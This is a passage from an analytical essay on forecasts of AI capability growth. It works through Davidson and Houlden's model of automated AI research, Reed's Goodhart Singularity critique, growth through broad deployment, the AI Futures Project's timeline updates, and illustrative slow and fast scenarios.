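With the median values, the run starts with *r* = 1.2, *p* = 0.3 and a doubling time of three months divided by 8, or 11.4 days. The ceiling is 11 years of progress away, or 44 doublings at the paper's rate of four a year, so each doubling lowers *r* by 1.2/44, or 0.027. After the first doubling, the exponent is 0.3/1.2 − 0.3, or −0.05, so the second doubling takes 0.966 times as long as the first, or 11.0 days. Repeating the calculation gives the rest of the run.

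| Doublings completed | *r* | Length of the next doubling | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 9.8 days | 83 days |
| 15 | 0.79 | 11.6 days | 155 days |
| 20 | 0.65 | 17 days | 221 days |
| 26 | 0.49 | 41 days | 1 year |
| 30 | 0.38 | 115 days | 20 months |

Progress accelerates only slightly, and only for the first three months. After 20 months, software is improving more slowly than it did when people did the research. But it doubles 26 times in the first year, which would have taken 6.5 years at the old pace. Because software was only half of overall progress, this equals about 3.3 years of overall progress at the old pace.

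The paper's conversion may set the ceiling too low. If software supplies four doublings a year and accounts for half of all progress, a year of overall progress equals eight doublings, so the ceiling would be 88 doublings away. The first year would then contain about 35 doublings, or 4.4 years of overall progress.

The result depends less on whether *r* exceeds 1 than the usual discussion implies. With *r* = 0.8 and the table's other values unchanged, progress starts so fast that the first year still brings 1.9 years of progress, even though it slows from the beginning. With *r* = 2, the first year brings 5.1 years of progress. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from wide ranges. They give about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress would happen in one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten would.

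The evidence for *r* is thin. The estimate starts with image recognition, where the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden raise this to 4, mainly because better software makes automated researchers more capable as well as more numerous. They then lower it to 1.2, because the company would have no additional chips and because returns tend to diminish. Each adjustment is partly a guess, and the final range, 0.4 to 3.6, includes both rapid acceleration and rapid slowdown.

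A deeper objection is that past progress may not have come from the kind of research that the model automates. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel sees data as the main driver of progress and doubts that sample efficiency has improved much in recent years. If part of what looks like software progress came from paying thousands of doctors and lawyers to write tasks, automated researchers could not repeat that part by thinking faster. They could, however, probably write many of the tasks for programming and AI research themselves. METR found no sign of a serious shortage of ideas, computation or data in the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

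### How much room is left above today's methods

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more efficient software could become by comparing machines with people. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, a person learns with 10²⁴ operations. They assume that the first system able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ operations to train. Software could then become 10,000 times as efficient before machines learned as efficiently as people. They give a range of 100 to a million for this factor, and multiply it by a further 10,000 to 10 billion to allow for machines learning more efficiently than people.

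These figures compare computation, not experience. The potentially largest improvement listed would come from correcting the brain's shortage of data for its size. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data, counting one per second. By the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it should have two million times as many. Training a smaller network on much more data might reach the same ability with up to 100,000 times less computation. A machine built this way would need less computation to train than a brain, but more experience than a person.

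Other items on the list would reduce the experience a machine needs. Davidson and Houlden think better teaching material could make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, and better learning algorithms 3 to 30 times. Only gains like these would help a machine learn a trade in a few weeks. The model adds all the gains on the list into one number, so it can predict several years of "progress" without predicting that machines will learn new jobs as quickly as people.

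Patel describes the AI companies' plan as automating AI research first and then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He leaves open whether systems that learn so inefficiently can do this. One advantage they have is that sample efficiency on text is easy to score. A researcher can train a model on 100 million words and measure how well it predicts new text, so machines can practise this research with automatic feedback. But success on text may not carry over to learning a job.

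### The Goodhart Singularity

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that machines may soon automate AI research but denies that superhuman ability at everything else would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed argues that automated researchers cut off from the world would improve their systems' test scores, but these gains would not carry over to real work.

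Reed claims that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and cites the unevenness of AI abilities as evidence that this applies to machines too. AI companies lack the data for this practice. For most jobs, the public record contains descriptions and advice but not the steps somebody took. Reed argues that training a model on such text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Reed's example is the card game Dominion, which Claude can write about convincingly but doesn't play very well. Code is unusual because the text is the work itself. To show how much this matters, Reed asks how fast coding models would have improved if the internet had never existed, and guesses that their improvement would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

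Reed thinks better sample efficiency doesn't help when there is no data, because even a learner that needs a thousand times less data still needs some. Simulation doesn't help either, because the automated researchers can't tell whether a simulated negotiation is realistic without knowing how real ones end. In markets, the necessary information may not exist yet. What customers will pay for a new product depends on preferences they reveal only when somebody offers it to them, so no amount of computation can determine it beforehand.

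A natural reply is that machines don't need to know everything in advance if they can learn on the job. People start new jobs without data about that workplace, and many are useful within weeks. GPT-6 Astra similarly worked out unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people did. Reed answers that researchers can't develop a good method for learning on the job without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

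This answer seems too strong. Researchers could test a new method on skills that already have records, by keeping those records out of a model's training and measuring how quickly it learned each skill. They could use real programming projects, past legal cases or newly invented games. Such tests would cover skills with fast, clear feedback much better than the rest, so Reed's worry remains reasonable for managing people or starting a company. Reed makes a convincing case that machines need contact with the world, but not that the contact has to be long. A learner with no data about a job needs some experience of it, but whether it needs three weeks or thirty years depends on its sample efficiency, which Reed sets aside.

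### Growth through broad deployment

Even if machines need long practice in the world, their abilities could still grow quickly. Reed credits Patel with the idea of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Copies of a model would work in many jobs across the economy, and the model would improve from what they learned there rather than in a closed data centre.

This kind of growth also reinforces itself, because a more useful model gets more work, which gives it more experience, which makes it more useful. Cursor already runs a small version of this loop with its suggestions to programmers.

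Deployment is slower than research inside a data centre because it depends on other people. Customers have to adopt the model, let it do important work and agree to share the results. Reed expects organisations that hold records of these results to gain bargaining power, and thinks AI companies might avoid the problem by taking over whole lines of business. Some results also take years to arrive, such as whether a bridge design was sound.

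This kind of growth would be easier to see coming. People outside the company would notice machines entering one occupation after another, while an explosion inside a data centre could be well advanced before anyone else knew about it.

### Why the forecasts differ

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI capabilities to grow rapidly soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), all the forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They mean a system that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will also outperform top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027.

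The group used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for automated research | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

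METR's estimate influenced the forecast more than any other factor. The group takes it to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported almost no change in timelines, and even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast, but it also suggests that the model was wrong in some way, and the group could not determine how. If the true figure is closer to the 1.4 that METR got by including other companies' models, there is much less reason for the change.

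Others read the same evidence more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said that METR's report "is missing too much". The disagreement is mostly about whether machines can learn the parts of AI research that nobody can score quickly. The methods in the table assume that machines' judgement will keep improving at least as fast as it has recently.

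The AI Futures Project and Reed disagree mainly about what happens once machines can do AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks the machines then have a good chance of mastering nearly everything else within months. That requires either research skills that carry over to other work or a great improvement in sample efficiency. Reed thinks neither would help much without years of deployment.

Ord and Byrnes argue about learning rather than dates, but their views bear on the same disagreement. If reinforcement learning mainly improves a model at the tasks it practises, as Ord expects, AI research could speed up enormously while skills that machines rarely practise lag behind. This is close to Reed's view. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would presumably need far less experience than today's models, but how fast its abilities could spread beyond AI research would depend on how much of a long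 education has to happen one step after another, which Byrnes left open.

### A slow and a fast scenario

In a slow scenario, machines take over AI research at the end of 2028, and software progress becomes four times as fast, compared with a median of eight times in Forethought's model. A fourfold speed-up is not much above today's pace, since a 1.7-fold speed-up of all progress implies that software is already improving about 2.4 times as fast as before. Improvements are also harder to find, so *r* is 0.8. With the other values unchanged, software supplies the equivalent of 1.4 years of overall progress in 2029. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, it adds another half-year, for a total of 1.9 years. In 2030 the total falls to 1.1 years, which is almost the old pace.

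Other skills then arrive one at a time. Suppose a model is learning to negotiate supply contracts. It takes three months to see whether a deal has worked out, and the model needs 20 rounds of practice, each building on the one before. Learning the skill would take five years, however many copies negotiate at once. A model that began at the start of 2029 would be ready in 2034.

In a fast scenario, machines take over AI research in the middle of 2027, software progress becomes eight times as fast, and *r* is 2. Software doubles 32 times in the first five months, equivalent to four years of overall progress. At the fastest point, it doubles every 2.7 days. GLM-5's main training would have taken about 20 days on 10,000 chips, so the automated researchers would have to greatly shorten training or improve their models without retraining them from scratch. Davidson and Houlden tested a version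 of their model in which some of the gains go into shorter training, and the results over a year were almost the same.

Suppose the automated researchers also find a way for models to learn from experience as efficiently as people do, and the contract negotiator then needs two rounds instead of 20. If it starts at the beginning of 2028, it is ready by the middle of the year, after six months instead of five years. All of the time saved comes from needing fewer rounds, because faster software progress would not shorten the three months it takes to learn how each deal turned out. If the researchers instead made training a thousand times cheaper but the model still needed 20 rounds, it would not be ready until 2033.
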